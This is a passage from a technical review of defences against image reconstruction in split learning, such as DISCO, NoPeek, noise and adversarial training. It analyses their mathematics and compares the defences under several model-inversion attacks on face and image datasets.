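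Singh and colleagues write that DISCO gives a "guaranteed reduction in mutual information", but their mathematics does not establish this. The data processing inequality guarantees that pruning can't add information about the image. It leaves open the possibility that pruning removes none, as when the deleted channels only repeat what the others contain. To calculate the reduction, they analyse a simpler scheme that multiplies the activation by a random variable P, equal to 0 or 1. Their reduction simplifies to

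H(ĥP | ĥ) − H(P)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is never greater than zero. For anyone who knows ĥ, the only uncertainty left in ĥP comes from P, so the first term can't exceed the second. DISCO's real mask also depends on the image, unlike P. In the thesis, Singh names a formal guarantee as the next step before anyone deploys the method.

### DISCO's results on faces

The main reconstruction test used likelihood maximisation, the white-box search through the weights of an untrained network. The table shows the results for CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs.

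| Defence | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 31.58 ± 2.44 | 97.35 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 ± 0.12 | 20.49 ± 5.94 | 97.15 |
| DISCO | 0.38 ± 0.09 | 11.61 ± 1.91 | 95.66 |

DISCO lowered SSIM by 0.50 and accuracy by 1.69 points, while adversarial training lowered SSIM by 0.20 and accuracy by 0.20 points. The two results are at different accuracies, so part of DISCO's advantage may come from a stronger setting. The gap in SSIM is still large for such a small difference in accuracy.

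A third score in the same comparison, the absolute pixel error, is almost the same for adversarial training (123.3) and DISCO (125.3). This score is hard to interpret because the undefended model's absolute error is 108.8, while its PSNR of 31.58 corresponds to an error of about 7 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The two scores can't both be average errors on that scale.

Singh and colleagues also varied the split point across the first seven blocks of the ResNet-18. With the other defences, reconstructions became clearer at shallower split points, as expected. With DISCO at R = 0.6, the attack failed at every depth. They take this as support for the spatial decoupler, but the mismatch described earlier could also explain it. Their attack compares each candidate's full activation with the pruned one, so the zeroed channels distort the comparison. An attacker who applied the mask to the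 candidates as well would avoid this mismatch.

Singh, Chopra and colleagues' second attack uses a supervised decoder, an inverse network trained on pairs of pruned activations and images. *Supplementary Material for DISCO* reports that the decoder did "significantly better" than likelihood maximisation against DISCO, but that likelihood maximisation did much better against every other technique they tried. The evidence is pictures, with no scores for the decoder. This means that the SSIM of 0.38 comes from the weaker of the two attacks on DISCO, while the scores in the other rows come from the stronger one.

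The reversal makes sense if the zeros were steering the search towards wrong reconstructions. An inverse network doesn't have to reproduce the activation. During training, it learns to rely on the channels that are rarely zero, even without explicit information that a mask exists.

Singh and colleagues report that the faces the decoder reconstructed looked realistic but were no longer recognisable as the original people. Their evidence is a set of example images, though, and a face-recognition network might still have matched some of the reconstructions to the right people.

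DISCO can also hide one attribute of a person instead of the whole image. The simulated attacker is then a classifier that predicts that attribute. In a test on FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race, the server classified gender and DISCO was meant to hide race. Compared with undefended activations, DISCO reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 31.9 to 19.0 per cent and the server's accuracy on gender from 82.4 to 81.5 per cent.

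How much DISCO can hide depends on the server's task. When the task was to detect a smile, the attacker's accuracy at judging whether the mouth was open fell only from 81.4 to 78.3 per cent. A smile and an open mouth involve the same part of the face, so the channels that help detect one tend to reveal the other. The attacker's accuracy at judging whether the person had a big nose, which is less related to smiling, fell further, from 61.6 to 55.9 per cent.

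These experiments gave Singh and colleagues a reason to distrust the simulated attacker as a test of privacy. They report that attackers did little better than chance during training and warn that such a result "may give a false sense of privacy". A defence can learn to block the attacker it trained against and still leak information to a new one. On CelebA, a classifier guessed gender with 78.0 per cent accuracy from the activations of one adversarially trained model, compared with 72.9 per cent from the undefended model.

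### Distance correlation

NoPeek adds a penalty term, distance correlation, to the training loss. This statistic measures how strongly the activations depend on the images. NoPeek uses no simulated attacker.

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced distance correlation because ordinary correlation can be zero even when one quantity completely determines another. Distance correlation compares the distances between images with the distances between their activations. If images that are far apart consistently have activations that are far apart, the activations depend on the images. This works even when an image and its activation are vectors of different lengths, as they usually are.

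For n images x₁ to xₙ and their activations h₁ to hₙ, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the distance between every two images, a_kl = ‖x_k − x_l‖, and between every two activations, b_kl = ‖h_k − h_l‖.
2. Centre the distances. For the images, A_kl = a_kl − ā_k − ā_l + ā, where ā_k is the average distance from image k to all n images and ā is the average of all the distances. B_kl is the same for the activations. Without this step, one odd picture that is far from everything else could dominate the result.
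3. Multiply the centred distances and average them: V²(x, h) = (1/n²) Σ A_kl B_kl.
4. Divide by the same quantity calculated for each set with itself: R² = V²(x, h) / √(V²(x, x) · V²(h, h)).

The distance correlation, R, is the square root of the last result. DISCO's pruning ratio is also written R, but the two are unrelated. Over a whole population, the distance correlation is 0 only if the activations are independent of the images, in which case no attacker could learn anything about the images from the activations. In a sample, it is 1 only if the activations are a shifted, rescaled, rotated or mirrored copy of the images.

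R can therefore be high even when a person couldn't recognise anything in the activation. If a device rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same random order, the result would look like noise, but the distances between photographs would stay the same and R would still be 1. Dividing all the activations by ten also leaves R unchanged, so NoPeek can't lower its penalty just by shrinking them.

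As a small example of the calculation, suppose the images are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the client model turns them into 2, 4, 1 and 3.

| Two inputs | Distance between inputs | Distance between activations | Centred, inputs | Centred, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
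| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The sums in steps 3 and 4 count each row twice, once in each order, and also include the distance from each number to itself. Those distances are 0, but centring turns them into −1.75, −0.75, −0.75 and −1.75 for the inputs and −0.75, −1.75, −1.75 and −0.75 for the activations. Altogether the products A_kl B_kl add up to 5. The squares of the centred distances add up to 13 for each set. So

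R² = (5/16) / (13/16) = 5/13 ≈ 0.38

and the distance correlation is about 0.62. If the client model had sent the inputs unchanged, it would have been 1. The ordinary correlation between the two lists is exactly 0, which shows why Székely and colleagues wanted a more sensitive measure.

### Why a low value does not prevent recovery

In this example, the distance correlation has fallen by more than a third, but the attacker can still recover every input exactly using a table with four entries, because each activation corresponds to only one input.

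| Activation received | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The server can also be fully accurate on a task such as classifying inputs as odd or even, because it only needs to check whether the activation is above 2.5. So training could lower the distance correlation and keep full accuracy while leaving every input recoverable.

With more inputs, the distance correlation can fall much further than 0.62 without preventing recovery. If the client model shuffles the numbers 1 to 1,000 at random, the distance correlation between inputs and outputs is typically about 0.05, yet a lookup table with 1,000 entries still recovers every input. Only a value of exactly 0 over the whole population would rule out recovery. A useful model can't reach that value, because activations that are independent of the images are also independent of anything the server might predict about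 those images.

The same example shows how a defence can stop a search without removing information. Suppose the attacker receives a 3, starts from the guess 1 and moves one step at a time, but only if the activation gets closer to 3. The guess 1 gives an activation of 2, and its neighbour, 2, gives an activation of 4. Both are off by one, so the search stops at 1 and never reaches the right answer, 4. An attacker who only ran this search would conclude that the defence worked.

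Photographs are harder to recover than four numbers because no table could list them all. An inverse network has to estimate the input for a new activation from similar ones in its training set. This is easier when similar activations come from similar images, which is roughly what distance correlation measures. Lowering distance correlation may therefore force the attacker to collect more pairs or train a larger network. That could give useful protection in practice, but the value of R doesn't measure how much.

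*Reducing leakage in distributed deep learning for sensitive health data* (Vepakomma, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which presents the first version of NoPeek, gives a mathematical argument that lowering distance covariance, the unscaled form of the statistic, also lowers the product of two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the images and the activations. The paper treats this divergence as a measure of invertibility. But the divergence depends on how often different values occur in the two sets and does not depend on which input produced which activation. In the example, where the attacker recovers every input, the inputs and the activations each contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 once, so the divergence is zero in both directions. It would also be zero if the client model ignored the input and sent one of those four numbers at random, which would leave the attacker unable to recover anything.

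### Training with NoPeek's penalty

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, train the network to minimise

L = α₁ · DCOR(x, h) + α₂ · CCE(y∗, y)

DCOR is the distance correlation over a batch of training images. CCE is categorical cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which compares the correct labels y∗ with the predictions y. Raising α₁ relative to α₂ gives privacy more weight. The 2019 version used the logarithm of the distance correlation instead. A logarithm gets steeper towards zero, so that version pushes the distance correlation down more strongly when it is already low.

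In split learning, the client holds both the images and their activations, so it can calculate the distance correlation penalty and its gradient without the server. It sends the activations to the server as usual, receives the gradient of the classification loss, and updates its model using the weighted sum of the two gradients. The server model is trained only on the classification loss, since its parameters don't affect the activations it receives.

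NoPeek uses distance correlation, which has an explicit formula whose gradient backpropagation can compute directly. The DISCO paper lists NoPeek among adversarial methods, but NoPeek doesn't train a second network to reconstruct the image. It therefore avoids the risk that two competing networks won't converge. Vepakomma and colleagues also prefer distance correlation to related measures of dependence because it doesn't require the developer to choose and tune a kernel, a function that defines how similar two vectors are. The drawback is that training doesn't include any attack, even a simulated one.

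The client starts sending activations in the first training iteration, before the penalty has had much effect, which leaves early training vulnerable to reconstruction. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore add a burn-in period in which the client works alone before communicating with the server. During this period, the client adjusts the representations of its data to reduce their distance correlation with the images while keeping a high distance correlation with the labels. In their experiments, this step was crucial for preventing reconstruction in the early rounds.

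After deployment, a NoPeek client model runs exactly like an undefended one. It needs no additional network on the device, and its activation has no zeroed channels that would show the server what the defence did. But because the protection is in the client model's own parameters, the developer can't adjust its level or add it to an existing model without retraining.

### NoPeek's experiments

The 2019 experiments mostly measured distance correlation itself. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 0.95 with ordinary split learning and 0.19 with NoPeek. On microscope images of bowel tissue, it fell from 0.92 to 0.33, while classification accuracy stayed at about 0.69. Training needed more passes through the data when α₁ was larger. These results show that the penalty can lower distance correlation with little loss of accuracy, but they are weak evidence of privacy because NoPeek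 trains the network to lower that statistic.

Distance correlations are also hard to compare between experiments because they depend on how many images are used to calculate them. With only two different images and two different activations, the sample distance correlation is always 1. Subtracting the distance correlation from 1 does not measure NoPeek's effect, because Vepakomma and colleagues found in 2020 that ordinary training already lowers the distance correlation somewhat. In one of their experiments, it was 0.6 without NoPeek and 0.22 with it, and accuracy fell by a much smaller proportion.

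The 2020 paper also tested reconstruction by an attacker who has obtained some of the private images and their activations. Vepakomma and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with NoPeek and one without, then trained an inverse network on activations from each to reconstruct the images with minimal squared error. They used 90 per cent of the validation images to train the attack and the rest to test the reconstructions. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, this gave the attack 9,000 training pairs.

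The inverse network produced no meaningful images from the NoPeek model on CIFAR-10, but the comparison was visual, and the reconstructions from the ordinary model were also imperfect. On UTKFace, where the network predicts age, race and gender from a face, most reconstructions were unidentifiable and resembled the average face in the dataset. Accuracy with NoPeek was 0.82, whereas adding enough uniform noise to prevent reconstruction reduced accuracy to chance.

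These average faces mean that this network recovered little about identity, but a larger network or more pairs might have done better. Vepakomma and colleagues say that a better attack design may exist, and that they aimed to compare training with and without NoPeek fairly.

In a third test, the network graded eye disease from photographs of the retina, in which blood vessel patterns can identify a person. Reconstructions from both models lost fine detail such as these vessels, but those from the NoPeek model lost more.

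Vepakomma and colleagues also applied the penalty to a single attribute, lowering the activations' distance correlation with race instead of with the image. The inverse network then reconstructed the face less well, although its training never involved race. Hiding one attribute apparently removed or rearranged other features that go with it.

Most of this work concerned split learning. In *NoPeek-Infer*, Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2021) applied the method to split inference. On the project page *NoPeek*, Vepakomma explains that the owner trains the whole model on its own premises and splits it only for deployment. No activations leave the premises during training, so early leakage is no longer a concern. Vepakomma reports that the method resisted reconstruction on face datasets while keeping good accuracy, and links to trained models on which others can test their attacks.

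The original experiments don't show whether DISCO or NoPeek protects better. Singh and colleagues did not include NoPeek in their DISCO comparison, and the main tests used different attacks. DISCO's best-known score comes from a search that uses the client model's parameters. The 2020 NoPeek paper used an inverse network, which needs only pairs of images and activations and is the type of attack that worked better against DISCO. The NoPeek paper does not include a search with the parameters, even though it describes its attacker as close to the worst case.

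## How noise, dropout and other defences work

DISCO removes part of the activation, and NoPeek trains the client model to produce a less revealing one. A third common approach is to add random noise. Most other defences use one or more of these approaches, but one divides the activation among several servers.

### Removing values at random

Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee, who introduced the rMLE attack, also proposed the dropout defence. The device sets each value in the activation to 0 with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Unlike DISCO, dropout removes individual values instead of whole channels, and it needs no extra network on the device. The values to remove are chosen at random, so the choice carries no information about the image.

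However, a random mask drops values regardless of how much they reveal. The values it keeps are exact, and an attacker can often estimate the missing ones from their neighbours. If the device draws a new mask each time, the attacker can also fill the gaps by combining activations from repeated images. With p = 0.25, only about one value in a thousand would be missing from all of five identical video frames.

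*ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues) tested dropout on VGG-11, a small image classifier, split after its second layer. The network was already trained, so the server model had not been trained on missing values. The table shows the network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with dropout, and results for added Laplace noise of scale b.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5 |
| Dropout, p = 0.15 | 64.2 |
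| Dropout, p = 0.20 | 61.6 |
| Dropout, p = 0.25 | 57.8 |
| Laplace noise, b = 0.05 | 65.4 |
| Laplace noise, b = 0.08 | 62.2 |
| Laplace noise, b = 0.10 | 58.4 |

The attacker knew the defence and the client model's parameters, and trained an inverse network. Removing a quarter of the values lowered accuracy by 10.7 points but raised the attacker's mean squared error only from 0.005 to 0.009.

### Adding noise

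Titcombe, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, add random noise from a Laplace distribution to each value of the activation. The distribution has a sharp peak at 0 and a spread proportional to its scale parameter b. The device draws new noise each time it runs the model. It can do this without retraining the model or needing the server's cooperation, which is useful if the user doesn't trust the server.

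The noise defence was tested on MNIST's handwritten digits, against an attacker who used an inverse network and could not see the client model's parameters. The argument for the defence is that noise makes the mapping from activations back to images harder to learn, which implies that the attacker trained on noisy activations. Reconstructions were almost complete at a noise level of b = 0.1, kept the broad shape of the digit at 0.5 and were unrecognisable at 1.0. The noise had little effect on accuracy, but digits are easy to classify. On CIFAR-100, even b = 0.10 lowered accuracy by 10 points.

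The protection from a given noise scale b depends on the size of the activations, because noise that swamps small activations barely affects large ones. A client model trained with the noise on could learn to produce larger activations, which would restore accuracy and undo the protection. An attacker could also average 100 activations of the same image, each with independent noise, which would reduce the noise's spread tenfold and make b = 1.0 about as weak as b = 0.1.

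Titcombe and colleagues found that NoPeek and noise hid different information. Reconstructions from a NoPeek model were clear but generic, and lost the slant of an individual's handwriting. They suggest using NoPeek to hide a class, such as a diagnosis, and noise to hide a person's identity. Their images seem to support the opposite, since NoPeek removed individual features but left the class of the digit visible.

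Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, look for noise that the server model can tolerate. They leave the network's parameters unchanged and train only a noise pattern n, the same size as the activation, to minimise

L = CCE(y∗, f_s(h + n)) − α Σ |nᵢ|

The first term is the classification loss, and the second rewards large noise. The noise can therefore grow most where it reduces accuracy least.

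An attacker could easily subtract a single fixed noise pattern, so Shredder generates new noise for each image. Once a trained pattern meets the accuracy target, Shredder fits a Laplace distribution to its values and keeps only that distribution and the order of the positions from largest to smallest value. The developer repeats this until there are 20 distributions, each with its own saved order. To generate noise, the device picks one distribution at random, draws new values from it and arranges them in the saved order. For example, if the trained pattern was (3.2, 4.8, 7.3, 1.5), the third position always gets the largest value, and drawing 0.9, −2.1, 5.0 and 1.7 would give the noise (0.9, 1.7, 5.0, −2.1).

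The saved order helps accuracy but makes the noise predictable. Because there are thousands of noise values, the value at any given rank usually changes little between draws, so the device in effect adds one of 20 nearly fixed patterns. An attacker who knew the patterns could try subtracting each in turn. The paper's mathematical argument for privacy relies on the noise values being independent, but fixing their order makes them dependent.

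Across six networks, Shredder reduced the estimated mutual information between input and activation by 74.70 per cent, with a 1.58 per cent loss of accuracy. Mireshghallah and colleagues assume that the server knows the client model and has unlimited computing power, but is "completely oblivious" to the noise. The mutual information estimate doesn't show what an attacker could reconstruct, since the remaining quarter of the information might include the outline of a face.

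### Training against a simulated attacker

In adversarial learning, the developer trains the client model itself to defeat a simulated attacker. Li, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *DeepObfuscator*, simulate two. One reconstructs the image, using the client model's layers in reverse, and the other guesses a private attribute such as gender. Training repeats a cycle of four batches:

1. Update the client model to keep the task accurate and make reconstruction worse.
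2. Update the client model to keep the task accurate and make the attribute harder to guess.
3. Update both attackers while the client model stays fixed.
4. Update the server model for accuracy.

In step 1, the client model minimises

L_util + λ[MS-SSIM(x, x̂) − MS-SSIM(r, x̂)]

where x̂ is the reconstruction and r is an image of random noise. This pushes the reconstruction away from the photograph and towards the noise. The choice of score matters. When they used pixel distance instead, training altered some pixels around the face but left the person easy to identify.

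On CelebA, DeepObfuscator lowered the MS-SSIM of reconstructions from 0.946 to 0.318, while accuracy on the server's task fell by about 2 per cent. Li, Guo and colleagues then trained four reconstruction networks against the finished client model, three of which had designs not used in training that model. Reconstructions from all four scored between 0.310 and 0.318. When 40 people tried to match reconstructions to one of four photographs, they were right 28 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

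These attackers could learn from defended activations, which makes the test stronger than one with an unchanged attack. But the reported PSNR of 6.3 decibels is suspiciously low and may partly reflect poor attacks. An attacker who ignored the activation and always returned a uniform mid-grey picture would score at least 6.0 decibels on any photograph, and usually much more.

ResSFL applies adversarial learning to split learning with many clients. To protect the early rounds, one powerful machine first trains a client model to resist reconstruction, using another dataset. This training uses a large inverse network as the simulated attacker, and a bottleneck layer narrows the activation from 128 channels to 8. The clients then adapt the model to their own task, using a low learning rate and a much smaller simulated attacker.

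The attacking server in these tests had access to the parameters and to details of the training method and the defence, and it used the best of four inverse networks. Li, Rakin and colleagues aimed to keep the reconstruction error at 0.02 or higher.

| First dataset | Clients' dataset | Accuracy without defence (%) | Accuracy with ResSFL (%) | Attacker's MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 0.050 |
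| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1 | 96.0 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10 | FaceScrub (faces) | 82.2 | 65.2 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 99.6 | 99.4 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 0.005 |

The first row is the main reported result, where protection lowered accuracy by one point. On faces, it lowered accuracy by 17 points and barely reached the target. In the last two rows, the protection did not carry over.

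### Why another attacker may succeed

The simulated attacker's error is not a lower limit on what other attackers can achieve. If a is the simulated attacker and g stands for any possible attacker, then

min over g of E‖g(h) − x‖² ≤ E‖a(h) − x‖²

Training increases the reconstruction error of *a*, the attacker used in training, but privacy depends on the error of the best possible attacker. The client model can defeat *a* by removing information from the activation or by keeping it in a form that *a* can't decode, and the training loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

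Li, Rakin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained against their smallest inverse network. Its reconstructions stayed poor throughout training, so the defence seemed to work, but stronger inverse networks reconstructed the images with low error. Training against the largest network protected the images much better, though without the bottleneck layer it also reduced accuracy considerably. The largest network needed more than three times as much computation as the client model, so they moved this stage off the clients' devices.

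A defence against reconstruction can also fail against an attacker with a different goal. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained DeepObfuscator against reconstruction alone, the reconstructed faces lost almost all distinguishing detail, but a classifier could still identify gender from them with 93.7 per cent accuracy.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by freezing the client model and training new attackers against it. Both papers did this, but their main tests used only inverse networks, so they do not show how the defences would perform against a search with a strong image prior, such as DRAG.

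### Making similar images harder to tell apart

The Siamese defence, by Osia and colleagues, trains the client model on pairs of images without simulating an attacker. Training makes the two images' activations more similar if they have the same label and less similar if they don't, so two smiling faces should give similar activations even if they belong to different people. The device also reduces the number of activation values and adds noise.

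Li, Guo and colleagues note that the Siamese work did not consider reconstruction attacks. They tested how well a related method, which reduced the number of values and added noise, hid attributes such as gender. It gave the strongest protection in their comparison, but they judged its accuracy unacceptable.

Pulling activations together helps only if noise covers the small differences that remain. Conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), by Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, therefore measures the spread of activations relative to the noise. A developer can add it to an older defence as follows:

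1. At the start of each pass through the training data, add Gaussian noise to the activations and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes them as a set of overlapping clusters. The experiments used three clusters per class.
2. In each batch, assign every activation to the nearest cluster, then update each cluster's share of the data, πⱼ, and its covariance, Σⱼ, which describes its spread.
3. Calculate L_C = Σ πⱼ(−log πⱼ + ½ log(|Σⱼ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ|)), where Σₚ is the covariance of the noise and |·| is the determinant.
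4. Train the network on L_D + λL_C, where L_D is the older defence's own loss.

For a single value, the second term inside the brackets is about 2.3 when the cluster's spread is ten times that of the noise, and 0.35 when the two are equal. Lowering L_C therefore pulls together the activations in a cluster until the noise can hide their differences. The link between L_C and conditional entropy also supports a lower bound on reconstruction error.

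Xia and colleagues added CEM to seven defences, including dropout, ResSFL and versions of NoPeek. The table shows the average results.

| Dataset | Rise in MSE, training images (%) | Rise in MSE, test images (%) | Accuracy before and after CEM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 12.9 | 88.91, 88.92 |
| TinyImageNet | 19.4 | 17.7 | 51.66, 51.62 |
| FaceScrub | 48.2 | 40.1 | 81.26, 81.38 |

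CEM caused almost no loss of accuracy beyond that of the older defences, which was about five points on FaceScrub. But a 48.2 per cent rise in MSE lowers PSNR by only 1.7 decibels, and a 12.9 per cent rise lowers it by 0.5. The gains also varied between defences. On CIFAR-10 test images, CEM raised an inverse network's error by 29 per cent when added to dropout and by 5 per cent when added to ResSFL.

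Both attackers had the defended client model and all its training data. One trained an inverse network and the other used a generative adversarial network. This was therefore a demanding test of defence against learned attacks, but neither attack used a pre-trained diffusion prior.

### Discarding part of the image or activation

*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2026) removes information before the client model processes the image. The device divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 frequencies, as JPEG compression does. It deletes the lowest frequencies, which carry overall brightness and colour, and by default keeps the other 54. Training then makes the activations of randomly paired images more similar, whatever their class. Finally, the device adds Gaussian noise, using a formula to calculate how much a chosen privacy level requires.

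On CIFAR-10, InfoDecom reached 73.3 per cent accuracy with an attacker's MSE of 0.0843. This is a large loss of accuracy, since even the undefended VGG-11 in Xia and colleagues' tests reached 91.9 per cent. Without the frequency step, the same privacy level required so much noise that accuracy fell to 62.7 per cent. Yet the noise added little measured protection, as removing it lowered the MSE only to 0.0826.

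MSE may overstate how well this defence works. Low frequencies account for much of the pixel error, so deleting them can raise MSE even if the outlines of objects survive. Deng and colleagues tested the defence against one inverse network. Their threat model gives the attacker a substitute client model and similar images, but does not specify whether the attacker knows about the defence. An attacker with a strong image prior might be able to infer the missing brightness and colour from the edges.

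*LightSplit* discards part of the activation itself, during split learning. The device multiplies the activation by a fixed random matrix R with k perpendicular columns of length 1 and sends

h̃ = Rᵀh

Projecting an activation h onto the k columns of a matrix R can reduce it from 4,096 values to 512. The server multiplies the result, h̃, by R to restore the original size, but this does not recover the part of h perpendicular to those columns. Training also pulls each activation towards the average for its class.

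The projection roughly preserves the distances between activations, which helps the server classify them but also means that the projection alone would barely change the distance correlation that NoPeek lowers. With 8-fold to 32-fold compression, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 6.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 5.0 to 13.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. When the server trained a network to restore the activation's size, instead of using R, it recovered about half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100.

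In the tests, the server knew R and used it to restore the activations to their original size before running three existing attacks. The projection alone lowered SDAR's SSIM from 0.832 to 0.524. UnSplit returned completely black images, with identical scores at every compression level and for five other random matrices. This suggests the attack had broken down, so its failure is weak evidence that the projection protects against reconstruction.

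### Dividing the activation among servers

*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes PrivDFS, which sends different parts of the activation to servers that must not share what they receive. The device runs one convolutional layer, blurs the result slightly, mixes the channels, adds noise and reorders the channels. It then moves patches of the activation between positions and channels, and blends some of each part into the others. Each of three servers runs a ResNet-18 on its part, and the device combines their answers.

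The attacker controlled one server and could query the device, but did not know the client model's parameters. It trained a diffusion model on the resulting pairs, so it could learn about the scrambling from examples. On CIFAR-10, PrivDFS lowered SSIM from 0.952 to 0.432. Accuracy fell from 96.8 to 92.5 per cent, contrary to the abstract's claim of no loss. Moving the patches caused most of both changes. Without that step, SSIM was 0.909 and accuracy was 96.4 per cent.

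Liu, Wen and colleagues also trained a version of their defence against a simulated diffusion attacker. When the attacker had images from the same collection as the target's, this training lowered SSIM from 0.472 to 0.268 with almost no loss of accuracy. But the test attacker was also a diffusion model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defence works against other kinds of attack.

Another version gives each user a secret key that determines the scrambling. An attacker trained on activations made with the target's key reached an SSIM of 0.77 on those made with the same key, but only 0.19 on those made with a different key. The protection therefore depends on preventing the server from collecting training pairs made with the target's key. Supporting more keys lowers accuracy, which fell to 85.0 per cent with 16 keys.

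## Comparing defences under a fixed set of attacks

The original tests of these defences used different networks, images and attacks. A fixed-attack comparison puts every defence in the same set-up.

Zhang (2021) built an early benchmark of this kind in *Computational Privacy with Split Learning*. Zhang varied how many pairs of inputs and activations had leaked to the attacker, and whether the attacker knew the model's parameters and the general distribution of the data. The benchmark measured how well the attacker could reconstruct inputs and predict sensitive attributes. In *SIMBA*, Singh, Sharma and colleagues later combined defences, attacks and scores in one open platform. They also released a dataset of defended activations so that other researchers can try new attacks without training the defences again.

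### The procedure

An evaluator usually works through these steps:

1. Fix the network, the task, the images and the split point.
2. Run every attack on the undefended model to get a baseline.
3. Train each defence at several strengths and measure the defended model's accuracy at each.
4. Run every attack on every defended model, using the same test images, auxiliary data and computing budget.
5. For each attack, plot leakage against accuracy, with one curve per defence, and compare the curves at equal accuracy.

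Singh drew such a plot for DISCO and adversarial training, using SSIM to measure leakage. The points on DISCO's curve came from different pruning ratios, and those on adversarial training's curve came from different values of its trade-off parameter.

Every defence has to be tested at the same split point because the split point affects how much accuracy a defence loses. Deng and colleagues found that existing defences balanced privacy and accuracy poorly when the client model was shallow. A shallow split requires heavier disturbance of the activation, which lowers accuracy. A comparison at one split point may therefore not hold at another.

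Without the baseline in step 2, a score is hard to interpret. An SSIM of 0.8 could mean that the defence failed completely, or that it blocked much of what a very strong attack would otherwise have recovered.

If one defence is more accurate than another and also leaks less under every attack, it is better on this evidence, and the evaluator doesn't need to compare the two at equal accuracy. Matching their accuracy matters when one defence is more accurate and the other leaks less.

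### Seven defences in the GLASS study

Among the studies discussed here, Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind that includes both DISCO and NoPeek. They trained a ResNet-18 to make a yes-or-no judgement of whether a face in CelebA was attractive, and split it after its third block. The private set contained 80,525 images of 3,000 people, and the attacker's auxiliary images came from CelebA's remaining people. They tested each defence at three settings and averaged each score over the same 40 images. The search attacks ran for 20,000 updates, and the inverse network trained for 30 passes through its data.

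The table gives SSIM at each defence's weakest setting, where a lower score means better protection.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | rMLE | Likelihood maximisation | Inverse network | GLASS | GLASS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.97 | 0.608 | 0.723 | 0.685 | 0.808 | 0.833 |
| NoPeek | 79.97 | 0.006 | 0.233 | 0.376 | 0.554 | 0.678 |
| DISCO | 79.34 | 0.330 | 0.620 | 0.584 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
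| Shredder | 79.23 | 0.231 | 0.475 | 0.604 | 0.668 | 0.695 |
| Adversarial learning | 79.13 | 0.327 | 0.667 | 0.517 | 0.765 | 0.816 |
| Siamese | 78.74 | 0.155 | 0.451 | 0.614 | 0.797 | 0.826 |
| Laplace noise | 78.57 | 0.227 | 0.409 | 0.610 | 0.660 | 0.714 |
| Dropout | 78.09 | 0.563 | 0.717 | 0.612 | 0.790 | 0.797 |

How noise compares with dropout depends on the attack. Noise looks much better to an evaluator who runs only rMLE, with an SSIM of 0.227 against 0.563 for dropout. With an inverse network, the two defences are nearly equal on SSIM (0.610 and 0.612), PSNR (21.20 and 21.12 decibels) and LPIPS (0.352 and 0.350).

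A search attack has to match the random noise as well as the underlying activations, and no real image would reproduce that noise, whereas an inverse network trained on noisy activations can learn to ignore much of it. Li and colleagues observed that noise greatly disturbed the search attacks even when the attacker had the client model's parameters, while the trained attacks were fairly robust to it. Dropout disrupts a search less because the attacker can tell from the zeros which values are missing. Under likelihood maximisation, dropout at this setting lowered SSIM by only 0.006 from the baseline.

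The Siamese defence's rank varies even more between attacks. It is second best of the seven under rMLE and worst under the inverse network, GLASS and GLASS++. Its GLASS++ score is only 0.007 below that of the undefended model. Adversarial learning ranks second under the inverse network but sixth under GLASS++, as one would expect from a defence trained against a simulated attacker of the same general kind as the inverse network.

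NoPeek ranks first under all five attacks, and at this setting its accuracy matches the undefended model's. But its protection depends heavily on the attack, and the SSIM of reconstructions rises from 0.006 under rMLE to 0.678 under GLASS++. A study that used only rMLE would have reported almost perfect privacy with no loss of accuracy. Even the inverse network reached little more than half the SSIM of GLASS++.

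### Summarising several attacks

An evaluator who has run five attacks may be tempted to average the results. NoPeek's average SSIM in the table is 0.369 and Shredder's is 0.535, which suggests a wide gap. An attacker, though, would use whichever attack works best. If K is the set of attacks that a given attacker could run, the relevant figure for a defence D is

leakage(D) = max over k in K of SSIM_k(D)

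An attacker with the parameters and suitable face images would choose GLASS++, which had the highest SSIM against every defence at every setting. Against GLASS++, NoPeek defends better than Shredder, with an SSIM of 0.678 compared with 0.695. Nearly all of the gap between their average scores comes from other attacks, which this attacker would have no reason to choose.

K is different for an attacker who can only query the client model, because the inverse network is the only attack in the table that doesn't require the parameters. Adversarial learning then moves up to second place among the defences. Each ranking can be correct for its own attacker, which is a good reason to organise a benchmark by what the attacker knows, as Zhang did.

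The maximum has its own weakness, because adding a stronger attack can raise it more for one defence than for another.

### Problems in matching the defences

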